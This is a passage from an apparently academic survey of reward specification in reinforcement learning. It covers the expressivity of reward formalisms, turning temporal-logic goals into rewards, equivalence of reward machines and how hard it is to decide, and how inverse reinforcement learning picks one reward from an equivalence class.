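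Restrictions matter even more for wrappers applied to the expected return. A strictly increasing wrapper doesn't change the order of policies, so a formalism that allows only such wrappers produces exactly the same orderings as ordinary discounted rewards.

Functions of several expected returns match functions of occupancy measures in expressive power for a different reason. Each transition can have its own reward function, which is 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. The list of expected returns is then the occupancy measure. This construction needs one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, so a 10 × 10 grid with four actions would need 40,000. Subramani and colleagues also prove that two policies have the same occupancy measure exactly when they produce the same distribution of trajectories, so functions of these distributions belong to the same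 group.

The last equality also depends on excluding policies with memory. In the example with actions a and b, taking a first and b from then on has the same occupancy measure as taking b first and a from then on, because each action has a discounted count of 1 in both cases. A reward machine can give these two policies different values, but no function of occupancy measures can.

Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with limits on the number of rewards and on the wrapper functions. Their definition also allows the translation between formalisms to depend on the transition probabilities, which a designer often does not know.

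### From temporal logic to reward

A formula such as "always avoid obstacles and eventually reach the target" can be easier to write and check than a table of rewards, but most learning algorithms need rewards. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) ask whether formulas can be translated into rewards without using the transition probabilities. They require every policy that is optimal for the reward to be optimal for the formula too, whatever the transition probabilities are. The reward and the formula do not have to rank all policies in the same order.

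Discounted rewards fail this test even for "eventually reach the goal". Suppose a risky route reaches the goal at once with probability 1/2 and otherwise never, while a slow route succeeds with probability q on each step until it gets there. The slow route reaches the goal with certainty. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, its expected return is

q / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.01, the slow route returns 0.09, so the agent prefers the risky route, which returns 0.5. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the slow route's return to 0.91 and corrects the choice. But for any discount factor, a small enough q makes the agent choose the risky route again. With γ = 0.999, for example, the slow route returns only 0.09 when q is 0.0001.

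The proof by Alur and colleagues covers every discounted reward, including those that depend on the entire history. Suppose one action reaches the goal with certainty and another leads to a state where the agent waits forever. The first action must have a higher expected discounted reward by some margin. Beyond some point in the future, rewards are too small to overcome this margin. Now change the probabilities so that the first action has a small chance of failing, and waiting eventually leads to the goal but almost always after that point. The first action still has the higher expected discounted reward, although waiting is now the only way to reach the goal with certainty.

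Long-run average reward can express the objective "reach the goal". A reward machine that gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 on every step afterwards has an expected long-run average equal to the probability of reaching it. A similar machine works for "always stay safe".

The objective "visit the goal infinitely often" is harder to express as a reward. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit. A route that visits the goal on every hundredth step averages 0.01 per step. A riskier route, which has a 10% chance of never visiting the goal and otherwise visits it on every step, has an expected average of 0.9. The riskier route scores higher, but only the slower one is certain to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that no finite machine works in all environments if its only input is whether the agent is at the goal. They left open whether a machine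 designed for a particular set of states and actions could work.

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that a reward machine with finite memory can translate an ω-regular objective into average reward, so that any policy that maximizes the average reward is also optimal for the objective. The machine records which transitions have occurred. Once these include a loop that would satisfy the formula if repeated forever, it selects an action for each state in the loop and gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent takes those actions. If the agent deviates, the reward stops until a new transition occurs. The reward doesn't depend on how often the agent visits the goal within the loop. The number of memory states can grow exponentially.

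This result requires a reward with memory. Le and colleagues consider a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. It can stay at home, or drive to the station and back. Every successful trajectory ends with the car at home forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for staying at home. A car that never leaves has the same average. So any Markov reward that makes successful policies optimal also makes never leaving optimal, even if the designer knows the transition probabilities.

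The translated objective usually does not order policies the same way as the formula, so the two are not equivalent in that sense. Suppose an agent can stay at home or go to the goal and return, and the formula requires infinitely many visits. The machine selects the action of going. An agent that tosses a coin each time it is at home visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1, so it satisfies the formula. But it soon deviates from the selected action, so its long-run average reward is 0, the same as that of an agent that never goes. Le and colleagues prove that near-optimal policies for the reward are near-optimal for the formula, but this example shows that the converse is false.

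Another approach is to change the environment as well as the objective. Alur and colleagues show how to replace discount factors that differ between states with a single one, by adding a chance of falling into a dead end and rescaling the rewards to compensate. Other researchers have altered environments to turn temporal logic formulas into discounted rewards. Their methods work if the discount factor is high enough, but how high it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

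For some formulas, a tiny error in the probabilities can change which policy is best. Suppose waiting is safe and a second action leads to certain disaster. Now let waiting fail with probability 0.001 on each step, and let the second action lead to permanent safety with probability 0.001. An agent that waits forever will eventually fail, so the best policy for "always stay safe" is to take the second action, with its 0.1% chance of success. An agent that learned this policy from the slightly wrong probabilities would always fail in the original environment. Discounted returns, by contrast, change only slightly when the probabilities do. Alur and colleagues use this difference to prove that no translation of "always stay safe" into an objective with this stability can guarantee that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal, even if the translation also changes the environment.

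### Whether inexpressible preferences are reasonable

Subramani and colleagues question the most expressive formalisms. Suppose there are finitely many possible trajectories, and preferences between policies depend only on the trajectories they produce. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, any ordering that a function of trajectories cannot express violates independence or continuity. Anyone who thinks preferences should satisfy these axioms therefore has little reason to want a more expressive formalism.

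This doubt does not apply to "reach B eventually" or to the petrol station. A function of trajectories can express both by assigning 1 to success and 0 to failure, so these preferences are rational and consistent with the axioms. Discounted rewards or long-run averages fail to express them because these formalisms combine rewards over time in too restrictive a way.

Constraints are a more serious test. Suppose a firm wants as much profit as possible with average emissions of at most 1. Plan A has a profit of 1 and emissions of 1, plan B has a profit of 3 and emissions of 2, and closing down gives 0 for both. The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. If each plan is combined with a 50% chance of closing down, both combinations are within the limit, and the one with B has an average profit of 1.5 against 0.5. The preference therefore reverses, which violates independence. Bowling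 and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that constrained objectives do not always count as goals in their sense. One could reply that the limit is a crude substitute for the harm from emissions, and that the firm should subtract a price for that harm from its profit. But if the limit is a legal requirement, the firm has to meet it whether or not its preferences satisfy the axiom.

Risk aversion is another disputed case. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 from a coin toss, then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Its objective is the average total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the toss always gives a total of 1 and so scores 1, but the agent must remember the toss. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to temporal indifference and propose adding the missing information to the state.

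The best policy is therefore expressible, but the ranking of all policies is not, because the objective also violates independence. A certain total of 1 is better than a certain total of 0. Yet a 25% chance of 1, with 0 otherwise, scores 0.25 − 3 × 0.1875 = −0.31, which is worse than a certain 0. Ranking a chance of gain with no risk of loss below no gain at all is hard to defend, so violating independence is a real flaw in this objective, though it is not obviously one in the case of a legal limit.

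Completeness is also open to question. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared. Each of the seventeen formalisms ranks every pair of policies, so none can express the objective of someone who neither prefers one of two policies nor is indifferent between them.

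## Objectives with memory: reward machines, temporal logic and programs

A reward that depends only on the latest transition is a list of numbers, so two such rewards can differ only in those numbers. Reward machines, temporal logic formulas and programs also have internal structure, and people can write the same objective in many ways. The first question is whether two specifications assign the same rewards to every history, and the second is whether they rank policies alike. For some formalisms, no algorithm can answer even the first question for every pair of specifications.

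### A machine for delivering coffee

A reward machine has a finite set of nodes, one of which is the starting node. A labelling function turns each transition in the environment into a label, such as "coffee" when the agent reaches the coffee machine. The current node and the label together determine the reward and the next node. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use the example of an agent that has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office. A simple version of their machine has three nodes:

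| Node | Label "coffee" | Label "office" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed (start) | go to "carrying", reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| Carrying | stay, reward 0 | go to "done", reward 1 | stay, reward 0 |
| Done | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |

The label sequence office, coffee, office gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The two visits to the office have the same label but different rewards, so no reward function that depends only on the current label could replace the machine. The reward becomes Markov again if each pair of an environment state and a node is treated as a single state, and the earlier results about shaping and policy orderings then apply to these pairs. A reward machine has finite memory, so, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, it cannot count how many times the agent has reached a state.

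Four variations on this machine show that "the same objective" can have several meanings. The first swaps the names of the nodes "carrying" and "done". The second splits "carrying" into two nodes that behave identically, and alternates between them. The third gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to the office, with or without coffee. The fourth gives 1 for the first coffee and then −1 on every step up to and including the delivery.

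Suppose that the agent starts at one end of a corridor and has to pass the coffee machine to reach the office, and that the discount factor is 0.5. The variations compare with the original as follows:

| Variation | Same up to renaming? | Same rewards on every label sequence? | Same rewards in the corridor? | Same optimal behaviour in the corridor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names swapped | yes | yes | yes | yes |
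| "Carrying" split in two | no | yes | yes | yes |
| First visit to the office | no | no | yes | yes |
| Payment in advance | no | no | no | yes |

The third machine differs from the original only on sequences in which "office" comes before "coffee", and those cannot occur in the corridor. If somebody adds a side door to the office, an agent with the third machine will ignore the coffee.

The fourth machine is a shaped version of the original, with a potential of 2 for "carrying" and 0 for the other nodes, so at this discount factor the two machines give the same return for every infinite label sequence.

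*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with the same kind of ambiguity as the corridor. The agent keeps a hypothesis about the machine that produces its observed rewards. Whenever an episode contradicts the hypothesis, the agent stores the episode and later infers a new machine that fits all the stored episodes. One task was to drive across a residential area, stopping at intersections on ordinary roads but not on priority roads. In a typical run, the agent learned a machine that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every label sequence the environment could produce.

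Two machines can also have the same optimal behaviour while assigning different rewards to sequences that do occur. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes an office where delivering strong coffee gives 2, delivering weak coffee gives 1, and the agent should not step on the decorations. The learner inferred a machine with one mistake, in which stepping on a decoration turns strong coffee into weak coffee. The best plan is still to fetch the strong coffee and avoid the decorations, but the mistake can change how policies that step on decorations are ranked.

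### Learning a machine from behaviour

A learner who sees an expert's actions but not the rewards has to infer both the machine's nodes and its rewards. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, work out how much of the machine such a learner can recover. The learner knows the environment's transition probabilities and the label of every state. The expert is soft-optimal and always knows which node the machine is in. For each state and each label history that can lead there, the learner observes the probability that the expert takes each action.

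Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent in an environment if they lead to the same action probabilities after every label history that can occur there. Machines that give equal rewards on every label sequence are policy-equivalent. The machine that gives its reward in advance is also policy-equivalent to the original, because shaping does not change a soft-optimal policy. For machines with one node, the definition reduces to the usual equivalence for soft-optimal demonstrations.

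The inference works because the expert's choice depends only on the state and the node. If its policy in the same state differs after two label histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. Suppose a hall has the coffee machine on its left and the office on its right. When the expert first stands in the hall, it usually turns left. After fetching coffee and returning to the hall, it usually turns right. After delivering the coffee and returning again, it has no reward left to earn and chooses at random. The expert's policy in the hall is different after each of these three histories, so the machine must have at least three nodes.

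The method finds a machine by giving a solver a yes-or-no variable for every possible arrow, which records whether a given label leads from one given node to another. Each node must have exactly one arrow for each label, and any two histories that produced different behaviour must end at different nodes. The solver tries one node, then two, and so on until it finds a solution. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then supplies rewards that make the observed policy soft-optimal.

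Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S|u² are enough to find a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u is the maximum number of nodes in the machine. In the proof, the true machine and a candidate run side by side in the environment. There are at most |S| × u × u combinations of state, true node and candidate node, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the loop between the repeats leaves the final combination unchanged. So if two long histories would rule out the candidate, two short ones would too.

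Much shorter histories can be enough in practice. In one test, an agent patrols four rooms in order on a grid of 16 states, and the reward machine has four nodes. The bound on history length is 16 × 4² = 256, but histories of length 6 ruled out all but six machines. These six were all the true machine, differing only in how the three nodes other than the start were labelled.

In another test, a robot must stack blocks in configuration a and then b, without passing through d. Success gives a reward of 1 forever, while passing through d gives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases the robot's later actions do not affect its reward, so the expert acts at random, and which of the two nodes it has reached cannot be inferred from its behaviour. More than 1,000 machine structures fitted the data when four nodes were allowed, but only one did with three nodes, apart from renaming, and it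 was smaller than the true machine.

The smaller machine can merge success with failure because it can give the reward for success all at once, as R2 does in the A/B environment. At the test's discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 on arrival and on every later step is worth 10, so the machine can give 10 on arrival and no further reward from the merged node.

### The choice of labels

Labels determine which objectives a reward machine can express. Suppose one coffee machine in the office makes strong coffee and the other makes weak coffee, but both have the label "coffee". Delivering either coffee then produces the same label history, so a reward machine that reads only nodes and labels cannot give 2 for strong coffee and 1 for weak. In general, if two states have the same label, swapping one for the other in a history never changes the rewards, so the reward machine cannot express any objective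 that distinguishes them.

Toro Icarte and colleagues' general form of reward machine weakens this restriction, because each node selects a reward function that can depend directly on the state and action. Such a machine could give a bonus at the strong coffee machine. But when the agent reached the office, the reward machine's current node still could not record which coffee the agent was carrying, because only labels move the machine between nodes.

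Changing the labelling function without changing the reward machines can also merge equivalence classes. If a faulty detector reports "strong coffee" at both coffee machines, the label "weak coffee" never occurs, and two reward machines that differ only in their response to it become equivalent. The labelling function is therefore part of the rule of interpretation, along with the discount factor.

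*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner knows the labels. The learner observes the expert's action probabilities after each history of states, and the solver searches for a labelling and a machine together. Policy-equivalence now means equal action probabilities after every possible state history. Histories of length |S|u² are still enough to determine which combinations of labelling and machine structure fit. In the patrol task, histories of length 9 left 36 solutions, one for each combination of the six ways to name the nodes and the six ways to name the labels. The learner can find out that certain grid cells play the same role in the task, but not that their label means "room A".

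The amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the histories. At length 9, the patrol task had about 414 million pairs of histories that the solver had to send to different nodes. The 2026 paper reduces the computation by querying pairs on which the remaining candidates split as evenly as possible between "same node" and "different nodes". This version needed 292,000 pairs and about half the computing time. It runs until the remaining solutions differ only in names, and Shehab and colleagues note that it could stop earlier if it could test whether the remaining candidates are policy-equivalent. They also assume that the expert's action probabilities are known exactly, although a real log provides only an approximation.

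### Machines with random rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) lets a reward machine output a probability distribution instead of a number. In its example, an agent finds equipment, mines gold or platinum, and sells the metal at a market where prices vary. The paper calls two machines equivalent in expectation if, for every label sequence, their output distributions have the same mean at each step.

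Such machines have the same optimal policies, since only average rewards affect expected returns. The converse is false, and the machine that gives its reward in advance is a counterexample.

This makes learning easier because the learner only has to get the averages right, but it still has to decide which observed rewards come from the same distribution. Corazza and colleagues assume that the learner knows a bound on the noise, and that two distributions have the same average whenever both fit inside a single interval whose width is set by that bound. Uniform rewards between 0 and 1 and uniform rewards between 0.1 and 0.2 violate this assumption, because the second range lies inside the first but the averages are 0.5 and 0.15.

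### How hard it is to decide equivalence

Whether an algorithm can decide equivalence depends on the language. In the table, two expressions are equivalent if they assign the same rewards, truth values or scores to every sequence, which is the strictest useful test.

| Language | Difficulty of deciding equivalence |
|---|---|
| Reward machines | polynomial time |
| Linear temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
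| Weighted automata with addition and multiplication | polynomial time |
| Weighted automata with minimum and addition | undecidable |
| General programs | undecidable |

The standard method for reward machines is to merge nodes that give the same rewards on every later label sequence. It first removes the nodes that no label sequence can reach and groups the rest by the rewards they give for each label. In the machine with two "carrying" nodes, both of these give 1 for "office", while "empty-handed" and "done" give 0 for everything, so there are two groups. The method then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same label. "Coffee" moves the machine from "empty-handed" to a "carrying" node, but a machine at "done" stays there, so these two nodes go into separate groups. No further splits are needed, and merging the "carrying" nodes gives back the original machine.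 Two reward machines give the same rewards on every label sequence exactly when their smallest versions differ only in the names of the nodes.

Finding the smallest machine that fits a finite set of episodes is harder, because the episodes don't specify the rewards for many label sequences. Xu and colleagues note that deciding whether a machine with at most k nodes fits the episodes is NP-complete.

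Testing whether two reward machines rank policies the same way in a known environment takes only a little more work. Adding the current node of both machines to each state makes both rewards Markov. The policy-ordering theorem then reduces the question to whether a system of linear equations has a solution with a positive scaling factor.

Linear temporal logic formulas can be much shorter than the machines that check them, which makes the formulas harder to compare. *On Relaxing Metric Information in Linear Temporal Logic* (2009) gives two formulas with the same meaning. Both require p at the next step, p or q at the step after that, and q at the step after that. One formula nests each "next" inside the previous one, while the other lists the three requirements separately and counts the steps for each from the start.

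Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent exactly when no sequence satisfies one but not the other, that is, when "φ and not ψ, or ψ and not φ" is unsatisfiable. Conversely, a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to "false". Deciding equivalence is therefore as hard as deciding satisfiability. According to *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010), Sistla and Clarke proved that deciding satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can therefore decide equivalence using memory polynomial in the length of the formulas, and every other problem solvable in polynomial memory reduces to it. The usual algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

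According to *Modal Fragments* (2026), satisfiability drops to NP-complete if the only temporal operator allowed is "next", or if the only ones allowed are "eventually" and "always". *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017) shows that limiting the number of variables does not make the problem easier, because it is just as hard with a single variable.

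Two formulas can be true on different sequences and still rank policies the same way. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin after the episode. "The agent delivers coffee" and "the agent delivers coffee and the coin lands heads" differ in truth value when the agent delivers coffee and the coin lands tails. But under every policy, the second formula is exactly half as likely to be true as the first, so both give the same ordering.

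Weighted automata assign a number to each finite sequence. Unlike reward machines, they can follow several paths through their nodes at once. Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald (2025), in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable*, explain that such an automaton needs one operation to combine the weights along a path and another to combine the paths. In their example, one path counts the a's in a sequence, another counts the b's, and the result is the smaller count. As an objective, this could score an agent by the number of complete pairs of coffee and post it has delivered. An automaton that follows only one path would have to remember how far one count is ahead of the other, which can grow without limit.

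If the automaton multiplies rational weights along each path and adds up the paths, equivalence is easy to decide. The automaton's memory is a list of numbers, one for each node, and each letter transforms the list linearly. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) gives the standard proof. Joining the lists of two automata with n₁ and n₂ nodes gives lists of n₁ + n₂ numbers, so at most n₁ + n₂ of the lists that can occur are linearly independent. If the automata give the same results on the sequences that produce these lists, they give the same results on all sequences. These sequences need at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 letters each, so two automata with three nodes each either differ on some sequence of at most five letters or never differ. The smallest versions of equivalent automata of this kind can differ in more than their node names, because any invertible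 change of coordinates in the lists leaves the results unchanged.

This linear algebra argument depends on subtraction. It fails if the automaton instead adds weights along each path and takes the minimum over paths, as in the example with a's and b's, because nothing can undo the minimum. In the 1990s, Daniel Krob proved that no algorithm can decide equivalence for all automata of this kind. *Simulation vs. Equivalence* (2010) notes that this is true even with a two-letter alphabet. If two automata differ, a search through ever longer sequences will eventually find a difference. But there is no computable limit on how long to search, because such a limit would make the problem decidable.

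Equivalence becomes decidable again for automata that follow only one path. Almagor and colleagues proved that an algorithm can also determine whether a given automaton has an equivalent of this kind, a question open since the 1990s. Their algorithm has no known bound on its running time.

### Rewards written as programs

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether what a program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Equivalence to a given program is a property that some programs have and others lack, so it is undecidable. It remains undecidable even if every reward program is certain to return a number at each step. Take any program P, and an environment with one state and two actions. One reward program always returns 0. The other simulates the first t steps of P at time t, and returns 1 for the first action if P has halted by then, and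 0 otherwise. The two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when P never halts. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Two programs can be compared approximately if they always return rewards between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is below 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, all rewards after the first 66 steps together add less than 0.01 to the return. One could in principle compare the programs on every history of 66 steps, but even with only two actions there are about 7 × 10¹⁹ such histories.

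Most goals don't need unrestricted programs. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, such as throwing balls into a bin or stacking blocks. They translated 98 of the games by hand into a small programming language. Each program describes how to play and how to score, and may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. An interpreter converts the program into a state machine and uses it to score a recording of somebody's play. For example, a program may require that the player hold a ball, that the ball then move without being held, and that it end up in the bin.

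Scoring recorded play is a practical way to test whether two programs differ. Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates new games, and used the interpreter to check whether these only restated the human ones. They found that even games of the same general type differed substantially in function. If two programs score one recording differently, they are not equivalent as scoring rules, though they may still rank players alike, for example if one always gives twice as many points as the other. Equal scores on every recording don't prove that the programs are equivalent, because the recordings may not include the behaviour that they would score differently.

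Translating descriptions into programs is also ambiguous. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that several descriptions can correspond to one game, and that a vague description can correspond to several programs. They left out six games because the descriptions were too unclear or underspecified. Different listeners may also understand the same words differently, and a goal such as doing well in school has no obvious program. For such cases, they suggest representing the goal as a probability distribution over programs.

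## How a learner picks one reward from an equivalence class

Data can narrow a reward down to an equivalence class, but a learning program has to output a single reward, so something other than the data determines which one. Often nobody chooses it deliberately. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and then treat it as the true one.

### How training settles the choice

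Suppose a learner sees the exact return of every trajectory from A in the A/B environment, where R1 is the true reward and the discount factor is 0.5. The learner can then work out every reward except the reward for going and the reward for each step in B, and it knows that those two add up to 3.

Suppose the program stores the three rewards as separate numbers that start at 0, and trains them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each number in the direction that reduces the error. The reward for going and the reward for each step in B always count equally towards a return, so training changes them by equal amounts and both end at 1.5. If they had started at 2 and 0, they would have ended at 2.5 and 0.5, because training never changes the difference between them.

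The parameterisation, the way the program computes rewards from its stored numbers, also affects the result. Suppose the program stores w and uses 10w as the reward for going. It can still express the same rewards as before, but each nudge to w is now ten times as large, and the reward changes by ten times the change in w. This reward therefore moves 100 times as fast as the one for steps in B. Starting from 0, the two rewards end at 2.97 and 0.03.

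Regularisation penalises reward functions that the designer considers undesirable. A slight penalty on the sum of squares favours the even split. A penalty on the number of nonzero rewards favours R1 and the lump-sum reward R2 equally, since each has two.

The split doesn't matter while the discount factor stays at 0.5. At 0.9, staying forever returns 10, while going at once returns 15 under the even split but only 3.2 under the split of 2.97 and 0.03. Writing 10w in one line of code would therefore reverse what the agent does if somebody reused the reward at 0.9.

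### Worst cases and averages

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the usual approach, which picks a reward arbitrarily, "best-case" because it works if that choice happens to be right. A worst-case method instead chooses the output that does best under the least favourable reward that fits the data. Lazzati and Metelli show in their work on robustness that if this output has to be a reward, the best choice may not itself fit the data, just as the centre of a ring is not on the ring.

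A learner can compromise by averaging over the reward functions that fit, but it must then give each one a weight. Giving equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 can favour some policies, even though it looks neutral. Suppose the agent has two actions in B, each with its own reward. The better of two random rewards tends to be above average, so going to B is optimal for 7/12 of all the reward functions and staying is optimal for 5/12.

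To remove this bias, Lazzati and Metelli limit the size of the optimal values and advantages instead of the rewards. Every policy then has the same weight in the expert's environment, though not necessarily in others, and the average has a simple formula. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the average reward is 1 for that action and 0 for the others, in every state the expert visits. For a soft-optimal expert, it is the logarithm of each action's probability. (Both formulas leave out a positive factor and an added constant.)

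When the effects of the movement actions were reversed in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, policies planned with these average rewards tended to repeat the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them, although those actions now moved the agent the opposite way. The average had preserved the expert's choice of action in each of those states, which may be of little use to somebody who wants the agent to reach the expert's destination.

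### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

When β is 1, the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy always include the logarithm of the policy itself. It is the reward that the formula of Cao and colleagues gives if every state has value 0. For an expert who takes one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the rewards are

log 0.9 = −0.105 and log 0.1 = −2.303.

The exponentials of these rewards are again 0.9 and 0.1. Because they add to 1, every state has value 0 for a soft-optimal agent, counting its bonus for randomness. The future then makes no difference to the agent's choice, so it takes the two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

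Under R1, a soft-optimal expert in the A/B environment goes with probability 0.55. The log-policy reward is therefore −0.80 for staying, −0.60 for going and 0 in B, where the agent has only one action. Staying forever returns −1.60 and going at once returns −0.60, a difference of 1, as under R1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that the log-policy reward gives the right differences in return between policies, provided the discount factor and transition probabilities stay the same. An analyst can therefore calculate how much better one policy is than another without finding the true reward.

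When the discount factor falls to 0.2, staying is better under R1, but going is still better under the log-policy reward. A soft-optimal expert with R1 would now go with probability 0.35. A soft-optimal agent with the log-policy reward would still go with probability 0.55, as it would under any discount factor or transition probabilities, because its values are always 0.

A recovered reward can reproduce behaviour without explaining it. A machine that picks its actions by tossing a weighted coin also has a log-policy reward, but that reward only restates the coin's probabilities on a log scale, and nobody would say the machine prefers one action to the other. To support the claim that an agent pursues a goal, a reward has to pass a test that the log-policy reward could fail. One such test is whether the reward correctly predicts how the agent will behave after the environment changes. Another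 is whether the behaviour fits a reward from a language too narrow to fit most policies, such as one that only allows rewards that depend on the state alone.

Analysts who need a single reward can fix the reward of one action in each state, as in the study of bus engines. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy is also enough. For example, requiring rewards of 0 for staying and for each step in B leaves only the reward that gives 1 for going. This reward still favours going at a discount factor of 0.2, unlike R1. But it is correct only if the true rewards for staying and for steps in B are 0.

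### The shortest description

Another way to choose is to take the simplest reward in the class. The standard measure of simplicity is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. K_L(x) is the length of the shortest program in language L that outputs the object x. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages L and M, meaning languages that can express every computation, there is a constant c such that

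|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

The proof uses an interpreter for M written in L. Putting it in front of the shortest M program for x gives an L program for x, so K_L(x) is at most K_M(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most c, the length of the longer interpreter. This constant depends on the two languages but not on x. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can still be arbitrarily large.

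Take two universal languages that differ only in one built-in word. The first has "inB", which is true on every step that starts in B. The second has "enterB", which is true on the step from A to B. Suppose that these are the shortest descriptions of R1 and R2:

| Reward | Language with "inB" | Language with "enterB" |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 stay 3 inB (4 words) | 1 stay 3 after enterB (5 words) |
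| R2 | 1 stay 3 not inB and next inB (8 words) | 1 stay 3 enterB (4 words) |

R1 is simpler in the first language and R2 in the second. (Nelson Goodman's artificial predicates create a similar problem for induction.) The theorem still holds, because a program can start by defining the missing word. The longer definition, "define enterB not inB and next inB", takes seven words, so an object's description lengths in the two languages differ by at most seven words.

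If one reward's description is more than 2c shorter than another's in one language, it is also shorter in the other language, since each length can change by at most c. For smaller gaps, the order may depend on the language. Shaping a simple reward on a grid of 10,000 squares with a random ten-bit potential for each square adds about 100,000 bits to its description, so the shaped reward has the longer description in both languages even if c is 10,000 bits. Description length can therefore rule out needlessly complicated shaping, but it cannot settle the choice between R1 and R2.

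In ordinary prediction, more data eventually outweighs the constant, because a wrong hypothesis needs more and more corrections to fit the observations. Equivalent rewards continue to fit equally well as more data of the same kind arrives, so the language still influences which one the learner picks.

### Separating what people want from how they plan

So far, the learner has known how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The learner knows the policy π exactly and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

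Suppose somebody in the A/B environment always stays in A. They may plan well and want to be in A, or they may have reward R1 and consider only the next step, where staying gives 1 and going gives 0. A helper who accepts the first explanation will leave them in A. If the second explanation is true, they will get a return of 2 when they could have had 3.

In fact, every reward is compatible with every policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce π. Observing the person in more environments does not solve the problem, since a planner can ignore the reward there too. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a preference for simple pairs would help, and identify three degenerate pairs that fit any deterministic policy:

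- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a planner that maximises the next reward, with a reward of 1 for the action π takes and 0 for the others
- a planner that minimises the next reward, with the negative of that reward

The reward in the second pair is the same one that Lazzati and Metelli obtain by averaging for a perfectly optimal expert.

These degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer to describe than the shortest pair that fits. A short program can compute the policy π from that shortest pair by applying the planner to the reward, and another short program can then build each degenerate pair from π. This assumes a "reasonable" language, in which such operations are short. A different language could encode the true pair as the single symbol 0 and make all others extremely long, and no agreed definition of "reasonable" rules such languages out.

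Another pair has nearly the same length as the true pair. Its reward has the opposite sign, and its planner reverses the sign back before planning, so it gives the same policy. A helper who adopted this pair's reward would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A description of human biases has to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what counts as irrational vary between cultures, and even within one person. Nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting a person's goals from their behaviour.

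This conjecture is the weaker part of the argument. The true pair may be very complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and its shortest description might use people's real goals and biases. In that case the degenerate pairs, which must include a description of π, would be slightly longer than the true pair. The lack of a simple procedure so far is only modest evidence against this possibility.

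Even so, the sign-flipped twin would remain a problem. In physics, two sign changes that cancel are harmless because they leave every prediction the same. Here the reward's sign matters, because somebody intends to take the reward out of the pair and maximise it. The two descriptions differ by only a few symbols, so the choice of language can easily change which one is shorter.

Counting running time as well as length does not help much. A planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to the other two degenerate pairs if planners can read the reward's code. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's goals or rationality that it cannot get from observation alone.

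Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such sets of assumptions. Both include the assumption that people plan the same way across similar tasks. One adds that the learner knows the true reward for some tasks. The other adds that people are close to optimal, so the learner's model of the planner starts by imitating an optimal agent. The demonstrators were twelve kinds of simulated agent on small grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones. The score was the return from planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible return.

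| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
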